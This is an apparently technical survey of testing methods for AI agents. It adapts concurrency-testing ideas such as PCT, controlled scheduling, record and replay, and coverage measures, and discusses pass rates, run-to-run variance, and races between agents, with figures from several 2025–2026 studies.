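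One of the bugs it found was in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which keeps a list of compiled code blocks and a flag that shows whether the list has any blocks. The bug occurs when the main thread removes the last block but pauses before updating the flag, and another thread then adds a block and sets the flag to true. The main thread resumes and sets it to false, so the engine skips a safety check on the next invalid memory access and crashes. The agent's first plan only required the two updates to happen in that order, and every run ended normally because a later update corrected the flag. Its second plan also required the invalid access to come before the correction, and this triggered the crash.

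REINS found six new bugs in two Mozilla projects, and developers have fixed three. On 52 small programs from SCTBench and the set of security bugs, it found 48 bugs, compared with 46 for SURW and 35 for random scheduling. On RaceBench, with five hours per program version, it found 769 of the 1,500 planted bugs and SURW found 731. The researchers ran each method only once, so the difference could be due to chance. REINS did worse than SURW on some programs where a variable had to build up to a particular value over many thread switches. The agent correctly identified what these bugs required, but its plans could not control every switch.

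On the small programs, REINS needed at most about 100 controlled runs per bug, while the other methods sometimes needed thousands. But it took 100 to 1,000 times as long, with a median of seven minutes, because the agent spends most of the time reasoning. On RaceBench, it processed between 5.7 million and 153 million input tokens per program version. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models were already available, so the running time, token use and results may improve.

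When REINS finds no bugs, the result also carries no guarantee like PCT's, because the chance of finding a bug depends on whether the agent identifies it as a possibility. The REINS paper suggests running random scheduling first, which takes little compute, and leaving the harder bugs to the agent. On a video encoder with 100 planted bugs, random scheduling found 30, and REINS found those 30 and 38 more.

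## How agents are tested now: repeated runs and pass rates

The usual way to test an AI agent is to run it several times on each task in a set and report how often it succeeds. This resembles stress testing, whose weakness is that a tester's machine may produce different schedules from a customer's. Supporters of repeated runs can answer that this matters less for agents, because the sampler is part of the product. If developers test the same model and settings they sell, test runs and customers' runs draw on the same probabilities. An agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of test runs should then succeed on about 90 per cent of similar requests.

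*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that nondeterminism in an agent is a feature that tests must allow for, whereas developers treat a flaky test as a defect to remove. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) calls single-attempt success a central measure of performance, because customers mainly want a request to succeed the first time. A success rate with an error bar estimates this directly, without requiring the tester to control the sampler or list the possible trajectories.

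### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three measures summarise repeated runs. Suppose that each run on a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value if p = 0.9 and k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Chance that one run succeeds | p | 90% |
| pass@k | Chance that at least one of k runs succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> | 99.999999% |
| pass^k | Chance that all k runs succeed | p<sup>k</sup> | 43% |

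An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has less than an even chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 90 per cent chance of doing so, it would need to succeed on 98.7 per cent of runs.

pass@k is useful when somebody can check the results and keep a good one, as with code that comes with a test suite. pass^k is more relevant to the refund agent, because a customer who receives the wrong amount gains nothing if the next run would have been right. Chen and colleagues introduced the standard estimate of pass@k in 2021 for models that write short programs. Milletarì and Kundu credit pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents use tools and talk to users.

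To estimate pass^k from m runs of which c succeeded, testers calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(m, k).

If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five runs. Of these, 126 leave out the failed run, so the estimated chance that five runs all succeed is 50 per cent. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power would give 59 per cent, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average.

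They also warn testers to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Suppose two agents both average 90 per cent on ten tasks. One has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, so its pass^8 is 43 per cent. The other always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90 per cent.

An agent can have a high pass^k without doing the same thing each time. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, notes that the measure scores only the end state and does not compare what the agent ordered for the same patient on each run.

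### What developers publish

Developers now commonly report averages over a few runs. According to Digital Applied (2026), the coding scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 are averages over five trials with default sampling, unless the card notes otherwise. Anthropic took competitors' scores from those companies' publications rather than rerunning the models, so the scores in one table may come from different procedures.

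Some evaluators add error bars to pass rates. In June 2026, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gave pass@1 scores on another benchmark, APEX-Agents, of 49.6 ± 3.9 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 45.0 ± 4.1 per cent for Fable 5. The difference of 4.6 points is smaller than the combined uncertainty of about 5.7, so the order of the two models could be due to chance.

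Error bars from repeated runs cover only what varies between those runs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared agents' scores under different computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous set-ups. Customers may use the same sampler as the tester but slower machines, so part of the objection to stress testing also applies to agents. A provider can also update the model after the test, and the measured pass rate would then apply only to the old version.

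### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

The February 2026 study of coding agents by Bjarnason and colleagues also gives the most detailed figures on how much scores vary. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults from real software projects, where an agent succeeds if its repair passes the project's tests. They tested all twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks. The 60,000 runs used 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls, or about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls per run.

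The models were Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding; and the larger Devstral-2. One scaffold, nano-agent, was a minimal program the researchers wrote. The other, R2E-Gym, had more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers had used it in training. These are some of the results for complete passes through the benchmark.

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average score | Lowest pass | Highest pass |
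|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8% | 65.0% |

In each of the twelve configurations, the best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a developer runs each of two versions once, an improvement of 2 or 3 points may therefore be only noise.

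Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation between passes for any of the six combinations of model and scaffold, and it increased it for four of them. It did delay the first difference between two runs. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median moved from the 5th token to the 56th. But runs still typically diverged within the first 1 per cent of their tokens, early enough for the difference to affect the result. Temperature 0 also cut the score of DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent by 11 points, so testing that agent at 0 would not show how well it performs for customers who run it at 1.0.

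On R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 per cent of tasks in a single run (pass@1), 52.9 per cent at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5 per cent in all five (pass^5). If every task had the same 34.4 per cent chance of success, pass@5 would be 88 per cent and pass^5 would be 0.5 per cent. The real figures are closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. Even so, it solved more than a third of the tasks in some of the five runs but not in others.

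Also in February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of progress, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs. This makes the scores poor evidence of how well the agents can program. The variance finding does not depend on the scores measuring programming ability, because Bjarnason and colleagues compared each agent with itself on the same tasks and tests. But the benchmark's faults may affect how much results vary. Memorised answers probably make results more stable, and tests that accept only some correct repairs probably make them less stable.

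### Stable averages, unstable tasks

Studies of other tasks also find large differences between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in 23 business applications, which the agents used through a web browser. The researchers restored the applications to the same state before every run and gave partial credit for each completed part of a task. On a task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 6 and 19 out of 28 points in three runs. On an expenses task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 80, 70 and 10 per cent, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 10 per cent all three times.

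Shi and colleagues attribute the differences to sampling at early decisions, such as which application to open first. An agent that spends fifty steps on an unfamiliar form may not have enough steps left to finish the task. They rule out the environment because it is reset, but this seems slightly too strong, since a reset does not control how quickly each page loads. Across four models, the best of three runs scored about 8 points higher than a single run. They call this pass@3, but it averages partial scores, so it is not comparable with figures based only on complete successes.

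*ORAgentBench* (2026) counts complete successes on operations research problems such as planning and scheduling. Its developers ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on each task, using Claude Code as the scaffold.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved at least once in three runs | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 18 | 7 |
| Medium | 41 | 18 | 6 |
| Hard | 34 | 11 | 1 |

Other results look much more reassuring. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images, repeated its whole evaluation three times for two models. The standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points, and the models' ranks did not change. When a language model graded the same trajectories three times, the grades varied by 0.95 and 0.79 points. Some of the apparent variation in an agent may therefore come from its grader.

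An agent's average score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks are not, because lucky and unlucky results cancel out. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of a coding agent in which the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But the agent passed only 15 of the 32 scenarios every time, failed one every time and was inconsistent on the other 16. The average may be enough for a developer choosing between models, but a customer with one of those 16 tasks would see the agent succeed on some runs and fail on others.

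Results may vary less between passes with stronger models. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports tests in which agents looked for the causes of faults in computer systems, with three passes on each of two models, Luna and the stronger Sol. With Luna, the agents solved 32 to 36 per cent of the cases in some passes but not in others. With Sol, this fell to 7 or 8 per cent, although the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points. One agent scored 62, 69 and 76 per cent with Luna, while a rival scored between 66 and 71, so a single pass of each could have put either agent ahead.

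### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A developer who has changed a prompt needs to decide whether to release the new version. Bhardwaj proposes a rule for this in a March 2026 technical report on AgentAssay, a testing tool. The developer chooses a minimum success rate, runs the agent repeatedly, and calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the developer needs more runs.

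Suppose the minimum is 85 per cent and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. Its observed rate is 90 per cent, but the interval runs from about 79 to 96 per cent, so the result is inconclusive. The result is still inconclusive after 90 successes in 100 runs. After 180 in 200, the lower end of the interval is just above 85 per cent and the agent passes. An ordinary test that compared 90 with 85 would have passed the agent after the first 50 runs.

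Developers can save runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping when it is strong enough. They should not simply recalculate the interval every time, because with enough looks a bad agent will eventually pass by luck. AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s to avoid this problem. It compares two hypotheses, for example that the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time and that it succeeds only 80 per cent of the time. The developer accepts a 5 per cent risk of failing the good agent and a 10 per cent risk of passing the bad one. The test then works as follows:

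1. Start with a score of 0.
2. After a success, add ln(0.8/0.9), which is −0.118. After a failure, add ln(0.2/0.1), which is 0.693.
3. Pass the agent if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25. Fail it if the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. Otherwise, run the agent again.

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs if the true pass rate is either 90 or 80 per cent, compared with about 100 for a test that fixes the number of runs in advance. An agent at 85 per cent takes around 80 runs. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for the agent at 80 per cent, but that figure does not follow from the formulas in the report.

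In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test needed 22 runs instead of 100. Every agent succeeded in every run, and an unbroken series of successes always ends the test at the same point, so 22 is the best case. Because the success rate never fell, the experiments also could not show whether AgentAssay can detect a fall. A second method, which compares features such as the tools used and the length of each run, detected changes in behaviour 86 per cent of the time. None of those changes made an agent fail, so this is weak evidence that the method would catch a harmful change.

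### How many runs are enough

To compare a new version with an old one, the developer has to estimate both success rates. With a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real drop from p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub>, Bhardwaj's formula requires this many runs of each version:

n ≈ 8.56 · [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

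For a task on which the old version succeeds 90 per cent of the time, it gives these numbers.

| Success rate of the new version | Runs needed of each version |
|---|---|
| 70% | 65 |
| 80% | 215 |
| 85% | about 750 |
| 88% | about 4,200 |

Most of the studies above used three to ten runs per task, which is far too few to show that an agent has become worse at a particular task. If the success rate on a task falls from 90 to 70 per cent, the new version still has a 17 per cent chance of succeeding in five runs out of five, while the old version has a 41 per cent chance of failing at least once. A developer who sees one failure in five runs therefore learns very little about whether the agent has become worse.

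The same five runs give much more information about the average of a large benchmark, because five passes through 500 tasks make 2,500 runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes each agent needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in the average. At the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes two passes, a 2-point difference nine and a 1-point difference 36. By the same calculation, five passes can detect a difference of about 2.7 points. The usual practice is therefore reasonable for comparing models on a large benchmark, as long as nobody gives much weight to small differences.

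Extra runs are no substitute for extra tasks, however. Milletarì and Kundu divide the uncertainty of an average over M tasks with N runs each into two parts:

variance = (variation between tasks) / M + (variation between runs) / (N · M).

More runs shrink only the second part, the variation between runs of the same task. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average pass rate was 48 per cent with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. The first part, which comes from the choice of tasks, matters a great deal to a developer who wants to predict how the agent will handle requests outside the benchmark, but not to one who cares only about those 20 tasks.

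Cost is the main reason for keeping the number of runs low. Bhardwaj's 7,605 runs cost $227, but most used fewer than 600 tokens, while the coding agents used several hundred thousand. For complex agents on leading models, Bhardwaj estimates $5 to $15 per run, so 100 runs on each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 every time the developer changed something. At 54 runs per scenario, the sequential test would cost $13,500 to $40,500. The developer can also reuse the old version's results and pay only for runs of the new one. Longer tasks cost more. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), evaluating that model on five AI research tasks cost $1,481, or about $300 per task.

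Bjarnason and colleagues accept that repeated runs are hard for university groups to afford, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run. Their case is strong for differences of a few percentage points. But a fault as rare as the refund agent's unchecked payment, which occurs in one run in a thousand, would lower the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to detect with any of these budgets.

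## Can a tester control and replay an agent's choices?

A tester who cannot do enough runs to find a rare fault by chance could try to force it, as a controlled scheduler does with threads. Enumeration, bounding and PCT all depend on controlling the schedule, so using them on an agent requires similar control over its choice points. In a single agent, most choice points come from sampling.

CHESS tries different thread orders but holds random numbers fixed. Musuvathi and colleagues reset the program's random number generator to the same constant before every run. CHESS also records some other values that testers cannot easily control, such as thread identifiers, so it can return them again. CHESS could therefore finish its search and miss a failure that occurs only after the program draws a particular random number. VeriSoft's VS_toss could cover such random choices, but only where the tester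 had added it by hand.

Some choices are hard to hold fixed. Thomson and colleagues left eight programs, with 26 possible test cases, out of SCTBench because the programs communicated over a network, used several processes, or relied on signals or event libraries that most testing tools do not control. An agent usually calls its model over a network and often starts other programs, so it would also have been a poor candidate for SCTBench. Thomson and colleagues add that PCT and random scheduling can sometimes still work on such programs. Unlike enumeration, these methods do not have to return to a point in an earlier run.

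### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Identical requests can get different responses even at temperature 0, though in theory they should not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports a test in which a large Qwen3 model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

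The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. A model makes an enormous number of such additions for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher.

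The order of additions can change between runs because the server's software chooses it partly by the size of the batch. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch to save time, and the same request can share a batch with different requests on each run. A customer's response can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. A common explanation had been that the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, which would make this a race between threads. Thinking Machines Lab found that this was not the cause. When the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics processor (GPU), the results were identical.

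Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in which this happens so that they always add numbers in the same order. With these batch-invariant kernels (small programs that run on a GPU), all 1,000 responses were identical. The new kernels were slower, however. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

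LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running models, adopted the new kernels. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a measurement in which SGLang's deterministic mode reduced tokens generated per second by up to 52 per cent. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch invariance slowed every operation it measured, and proposes padding the batches as a faster alternative.

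Batch invariance removes only one source of variation. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that responses at temperature 0 can also change with the type of GPU and with how the server splits the model across GPUs. A tester who wants the same tokens next year has to keep the same model, hardware and software.

### Who has control

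A model's developer can make these changes, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. They can also replace the sampler, for example with one that takes the second most probable token at step 40 and the most probable token at every other step. This gives them as much control over tokens as a controlled scheduler has over threads.

A customer who reaches the model through a provider's API seldom has this control, because the provider chooses the kernels and the batches. According to *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), setting a seed, the number that starts a random sequence, does not ensure that a remote service will repeat its output. But the customer usually controls the harness, which receives each response before any tool runs. The harness can save a response and replay it later, or replace it with a different tool call.

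| What the tester wants to do | Through an API | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Use a recorded response again | Yes | Yes |
| Replace a response with a chosen tool call | Yes | Yes |
| Generate the same response again | Not reliably | Yes, with batch-invariant kernels and the same hardware and software |
| Choose each token | Seldom | Yes |

A tester learns less from forcing an agent's choice than from forcing a thread's. Any thread that is ready to run could run next in practice, so a failure under a controlled scheduler nearly always reveals a real bug. A model gives almost every possible tool call some probability, but it may be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. If a tester makes the refund agent pay without checking the policy, the test shows that the payment tool has no safeguard, but not that the agent would ever skip the check by itself. To learn whether it would, the tester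 needs the model's probabilities or many ordinary runs.

### Recording and replaying a run

Record and replay does not require any control over sampling. Suppose that the refund agent has just paid a customer without checking the policy. A recording tool can reproduce the failure as follows:

1. During the original run, save every request to the model or a tool, together with the answer.
2. Restart the agent's program with the same message from the customer.
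3. Intercept each new request and compare it with the recorded one.
4. If they match, return the recorded answer. If they do not, stop and report the difference.

The agent then makes the same mistake in every replay, and nobody pays for model calls or sends real money.

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that records and replays an agent's run using a proxy, a program through which all of the agent's network traffic passes. During a replay, agrepl blocks outside network access. In 250 replays across five workloads, it achieved perfect fidelity, and the median step took 98.3 per cent less time because the agent did not have to wait for a real model or service. High fidelity is expected when every outside answer comes from a recording. A proxy alone would miss anything the agent reads from its own machine, such as the local clock.

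A full replay reproduces a failure but cannot test most repairs. If a developer adds a policy check to the payment tool, a full replay never runs the new code, because it takes the tool's result from the recording. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) addresses this with cut-point replay, in which the tester chooses which calls run live and which come from the recording. For the refund agent, the tester would keep the model's recorded decision to pay but run the new payment tool live, and the test would pass if the tool rejects the payment.

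Chawla and Koul tried this on six small agents with known failures. In one, the customer wanted to trade about $1,000 of stock, but the agent sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. For all six, the cut-point test failed with the original tool and passed with the repaired one. A test that took every answer from the recording failed with both tools.

They also introduced 192 small changes into the repaired tools to see whether the tests would detect them. The cut-point tests detected 51 and the full recordings detected none. Of the 141 changes that remained, 110 were impossible to detect from these recordings because they were in code that the recorded input did not reach or did not change the decision on that input. The remaining 31 changed only details that the tests did not check. None of the changes that the tests missed let the recorded unsafe action through, but each recording covers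 only one input.

Recording added 23 microseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes. Twenty full replays of every incident produced no differences. However, all six agents used a simulated model that always gives the same response. The experiment therefore shows that the replay mechanism works, but not how a cut-point test behaves when a real model responds to the repaired tool.

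### Exploring what else could have happened

People use "replay" for two different things, repeating a run and exploring its alternatives. *NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes between reconstructing a run using stored responses, which is deterministic, and giving recorded inputs to a live model, which generally is not. In the enumeration algorithm, the tool replays a run only to return to a choice point, where it takes an untried option. With threads, the program's code determines what follows, but an agent's recording has no responses for the new path, so the tester needs live model calls from that point on. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), a tool for comparing changes to an agent, therefore accepts a replayed comparison only if the recording covers everything the alternative decision depends on.

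Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much live continuations vary. They collected 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks, all using the same model at temperature 0. When they reran a task from the beginning, the same failure occurred 68 per cent of the time. Their tool, SymTrace, instead replayed the recorded run up to a chosen point and then let the model continue live, which raised the figure to 81 per cent. The share of failures that recurred in all three attempts rose from 41 to 52 per cent.

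Even with an identical history, about one in five live continuations did not end in the same failure. CHESS needs to try an option only once, because the rest of the run is fixed. But an agent tester who sees one good continuation learns only that the option does not always fail. Ruling out a high failure rate takes many continuations from the same point, and the 3/n bound applies to them as it does to whole runs.

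The environment also has to be in the right state. Suppose the refund agent cancels a delivery before it pays. During the replay, it receives the recorded confirmation, but nothing cancels the delivery in the test database. If a later tool call runs live, it will find the delivery still active. The tester can avoid this by restoring a snapshot of the database from that moment, or by running the earlier tool calls for real on a test copy. Luan and colleagues' guarantee for SymTrace likewise holds only if the tester resets, isolates or restores any outside data that matters.

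An agent's environment, like the state of a large program, is hard to capture completely. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) discusses work by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who showed that restoring an environment can fail to recover its position in a sequence of random numbers. If a simulated shop is restored without that position, it might give the next customer a different order number than in the original run, even though its files are identical.

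Other environments cannot be restored at all. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives production databases and services run by other companies as examples. Many actions can be reversed with a second action, but a sent email or a completed payment cannot. Testers need simulated versions of such tools, and the reliability of their results depends on how closely the simulation matches the real tool.

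A tester can therefore explore an agent's alternative choices, including through an API, but this takes far more computation than exploring schedules. CHESS could try hundreds of schedules a second, while one run of a coding agent can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. Starting from a recording avoids repeating the model calls made before the new run branches off, but the tester still has to run every call after that point.

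### Two agents and one file

When several agents share data, the order of their actions is a schedule, just as it is for threads. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures people blame on poor communication between agents are concurrency bugs. In one of their examples, agent A speeds up one function in a file while agent B fixes a bug in another.

| Step | Action | Contents of the file |
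|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the file | Original |
| 2 | B reads the file | Original |
| 3 | A writes its version | Original with the faster function |
| 4 | B writes its version | Original with the bug fix |

A's work disappears and neither agent gets an error. This is schedule 3 of the shared counter, with edits in place of additions.

The interval between the read and the write is much longer for agents than for threads. Yang and colleagues note that a model may take seconds or minutes to respond, while a tool call often takes milliseconds. Suppose that two agents each edit the file once, starting at random moments in the same hour. The edits have a 3.3 per cent chance of overlapping if each takes a minute from read to write, but less than a one-in-a-million chance if each takes a millisecond. Ordinary repeated runs should therefore find many races between agents that they would almost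 never find between threads.

Lyu and colleagues recorded such a race on a cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services. One agent had to repair services running a faulty software version, and another had to set up a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services to repair. At 4.5 seconds, the second agent read which version the service was using, and at 6.1 seconds it created the copy with that version. At 8.2 seconds, the first agent repaired the services on its list, which did not include the copy. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version.

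If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the right version. Testers can therefore define failure, for any task, as a final state that the agents could not have produced by working one at a time. The two agents never changed the same service, so a rule against both changing the same service would not have prevented the failure.

Lyu and colleagues then ran ten pairs of tasks ten times each. Without coordination, only 13 per cent of the runs ended correctly. They had designed the pairs to conflict, so this is not an estimate of how often agents fail in practice. Locks, which make one agent wait for another, improved correctness but saved almost no time compared with running the agents one after the other. Making an agent start again after a conflict used 83 per cent more tokens than running the agents in turn. Their own method notifies an agent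 when its information has changed and lets it repair its work. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn, and came within 5 per cent of the same correctness.

### Model checking for agents

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, applies model checking to simplified agents that read shared data, generate a response and then write. Khan defines four kinds of failure:

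- **Stale generation:** another agent changes the data between the read and the write.
- **Phantom tool:** a tool disappears after the agent has decided to use it.
- **Causal cascade:** an agent keeps working from a result that another agent has withdrawn.
- **Tool-effect reordering:** an agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended.

The model checker found an example of each with no more than two agents and two pieces of data. Larger systems quickly become hard to check. With two agents, one search covered all 9.3 million states in 38 seconds, but with three it passed 150 million states and did not finish in ten minutes.

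Khan's model assumes that what an agent reads determines what it writes. Real agents may write the same thing even when their information is out of date, so Khan also gave agents old and new values and compared their decisions. The decisions differed in all 43 cases for an agent that reviewed a document, 18 of 33 for an agent that resolved technical problems, and none of 100 for an agent that wrote definitions. A tool that reports every stale read would therefore give many warnings about orderings that don't affect the result.

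Khan also reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. Users' to-do lists disappeared at the end of a run because a later step overwrote them with an empty value. This is weak evidence about races, because the overwrite did not depend on steps running in an unlucky order and an ordinary test could catch it.

A more relevant example uses the agent framework LangGraph and only one agent. If a model requests several tool calls in one response, LangGraph starts them all at once. Khan asked GPT-4o mini to set up a database in five steps, ending with opening it to live traffic. In 22 of 30 runs, the steps took effect in the wrong order. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time and never had the problem. Khan simulated how long each tool took, so the 22 failures do not show how often this would happen with real tools.

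LangGraph's transcript listed the results in the intended order every time. A recorder that saved only the transcript would lose the order that caused the failure, so a recorder also needs to save when each tool finished. Chronicle does not yet record parallel tool calls.

### Putting agents under a controlled scheduler

A tester can control the order of tool calls without controlling the sampler. The harness holds every call until a scheduler releases it, treating each agent as a thread and each tool call as a step. Partial-order reduction could then skip orders that differ only in how they arrange calls that use different data, provided the scheduler knows what each tool reads and writes. Lyu and colleagues already require tools to declare this, because a call's arguments may not identify all the data it can affect.

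A search that enumerates every order of the tool calls would still cover only some of the model's possible responses. The scheduler can reuse recorded responses as long as each agent reads the same data as before. But when a new order changes what an agent reads, the model has to sample a new response, which may differ from one run to the next.

PCT needs less. If the random draws behind the agents' responses are fixed, the agents behave like deterministic threads, and PCT's guarantee applies. In reality the draws vary from run to run, but as long as they do not depend on the scheduler's choices, the guarantee holds for each set of draws that makes the bug possible. If a share q of runs has such draws, the chance of finding a bug of depth d in one run is at least

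q / (n · k<sup>d−1</sup>),

where n is now the number of agents and k the number of tool calls.

The lost edit has depth 2. With two agents and 20 tool calls in total, PCT finds it in at least one run in 40 if the agents always edit the same file, so 119 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If they edit the same file in only half of the runs, the same chance takes 239 runs. If they always edit the same file but the failure also needs a response that the model gives once in a thousand runs, the number rises to about 120,000, because PCT makes the order that causes the failure more likely but doesn't affect how often the model gives that response.

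## Which coverage measures carry over to agent trajectories?

A tester who can run an agent only a few hundred times needs to know how much of its possible behaviour those runs have covered. With ordinary code, a tester can count the lines that ran and divide by the total. Nobody has a list of an agent's possible trajectories, so the tester first needs a rule for when two runs count as the same. If the rule is too strict, every run counts as different and coverage stays close to zero. If it is too loose, a failing run can fall into the same class as a good one, and the tester may mark that class as covered after seeing only the good run.

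For threads, schedules with the same happens-before relation can safely be merged, because they all end in the same state. Testing every schedule up to a given number of preemptions is also a form of coverage, although it merges no schedules.

### Why the order of two file reads matters

Applied to a single agent, the same rule merges almost nothing. This is an inference from how agents work rather than an experimental finding, and it has four steps:

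1. Suppose thread A reads x and thread B reads y. If they go in the other order, memory and the position of each thread end up the same. Everything the program can do next depends on that state, so a tester needs to try only one order.
2. Now suppose an agent reads file X and then file Y in one run, and Y and then X in another. The files are the same afterwards, just as memory was.
3. The agent's context is different, because the harness adds each file's text in the order in which the agent asked for it. The model computes its probabilities from the whole context, so the two orders can lead to different choices.
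4. Both texts normally stay in the context until the run ends, so the difference can affect every later choice.

Swapping the two reads changes the agent's context, which is part of its state, so the reads are not independent in the sense that partial-order reduction requires. Rewording a sentence in the agent's plan also changes the state. Strict equivalence therefore merges two runs only if they match token for token. In the coding study by Bjarnason and colleagues, half of all pairs of runs of one agent had diverged by about the fifth token, so nearly every run would form a separate equivalence class.

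There are two exceptions. If one agent reads X and another reads Y, the order doesn't matter because neither agent's context shows when the other read happened. The order also doesn't matter if a model requests both reads in one response and the harness lists the results in the order requested, whichever finishes first.

### Looser rules

Ignoring the context and comparing only the state of the environment would merge good and faulty runs of the refund agent. Reading the refund policy changes nothing in the shop's database, so just before the payment, a good run that checked the policy has the same environment state as a faulty run that skipped it.

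*GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding a summary of what the agent has learned so far. Two moments in different runs count as the same state if both the relevant environment and the summary match. The method then merges ten runs of a task into one graph, with states as points and actions as arrows. In one task, an agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet in a simulated home described in text. Ten successful runs contained 60 actions in total, which merged into 11 states and 14 arrows. The agent began five runs by looking around and five by going straight to a countertop, but in all ten it later went to the same second countertop and took the same actions from there.

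This works well in a small simulated home, where a short summary can hold everything that matters. For the refund agent, the summary would have to record whether the agent has read the policy. The tester has to decide in advance to include that, which is difficult if they don't yet know what can go wrong.

Another reply is to compare the sequence of tool calls. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates tool names from their arguments. Comparing only the names treats the two orders of file reads as the same, but it also treats a $20 refund and a $2,000 refund as the same. Including the arguments distinguishes the refunds, but it also distinguishes the two orders of file reads and any two search queries that differ by a word.

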